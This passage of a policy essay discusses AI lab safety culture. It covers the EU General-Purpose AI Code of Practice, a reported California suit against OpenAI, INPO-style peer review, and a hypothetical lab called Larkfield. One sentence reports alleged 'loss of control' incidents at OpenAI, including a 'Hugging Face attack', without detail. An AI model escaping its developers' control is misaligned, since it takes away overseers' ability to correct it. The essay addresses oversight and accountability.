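The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. The chapter's provision on outside evaluators covers only models, so a lab can run its own staff survey and judge its own culture to be healthy.

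Even so, reviewers can use the code. They could ask a lab that has signed it for the survey questions, the response rate in each department, and the five most recent reports that led to a change. If the lab refused, it would have to explain why it keeps this evidence from outsiders after promising to promote such a culture.

#### The suit against OpenAI

According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticised a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and no court has yet heard OpenAI's defence. A court can order a company to produce messages that a voluntary reviewer might never see, and a settlement could include an outside monitor.

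The suit may also discourage labs from asking for honest criticism. A cautious lawyer might tell Larkfield not to commission a culture review, because a finding that managers ignore late safety concerns could become evidence against the lab. INPO's members deal with this risk by keeping its documents out of litigation wherever they can. A lab that did the same could get frank advice more easily, but people harmed by its models would have more trouble proving that managers had known of a danger.

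### Could the labs copy INPO?

The accord's six signatories could hire one team to review them all, and meet once a year to hear each other's grades. At INPO's cost of roughly $1.5 million per site, six reviews would cost about $9 million a year, which the signatories can afford.

AI labs have less reason to help each other than the nuclear utilities had. After an accident at one reactor, people distrusted all reactors, but a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic. A chief executive who heard that a rival had scored a 4 might be more pleased than worried, and might be tempted to tell a journalist. But labs do share some of the consequences of each other's failures. The accord was a response to public concern about AI companies in general, and a serious disaster at one lab could bring strict rules for all of them. That shared interest may grow, but it would be better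 not to wait for an accident like Three Mile Island to strengthen it.

Larkfield could start alone by agreeing to answer every recommendation in public within 60 days, naming the person responsible and a deadline for the change. A year later, two of the original reviewers would return with two new ones. Larkfield's insurer and largest customers would get the report on the same day as its directors, so the company couldn't quietly shelve it.

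The returning reviewers would have to check whether daily work had changed, as well as read the new policies. Suppose Larkfield accepted 12 recommendations and reports that it has completed nine. The reviewers find nine new policies, but night-shift staff can describe only four changes to their work. Staff now spend four minutes on each alert instead of 90 seconds, and the handover form has a space for doubts. A new rule also lets anyone wake the on-call engineer without asking a manager. Nobody has used the rule yet, so the reviewers ask Priya whether she would.
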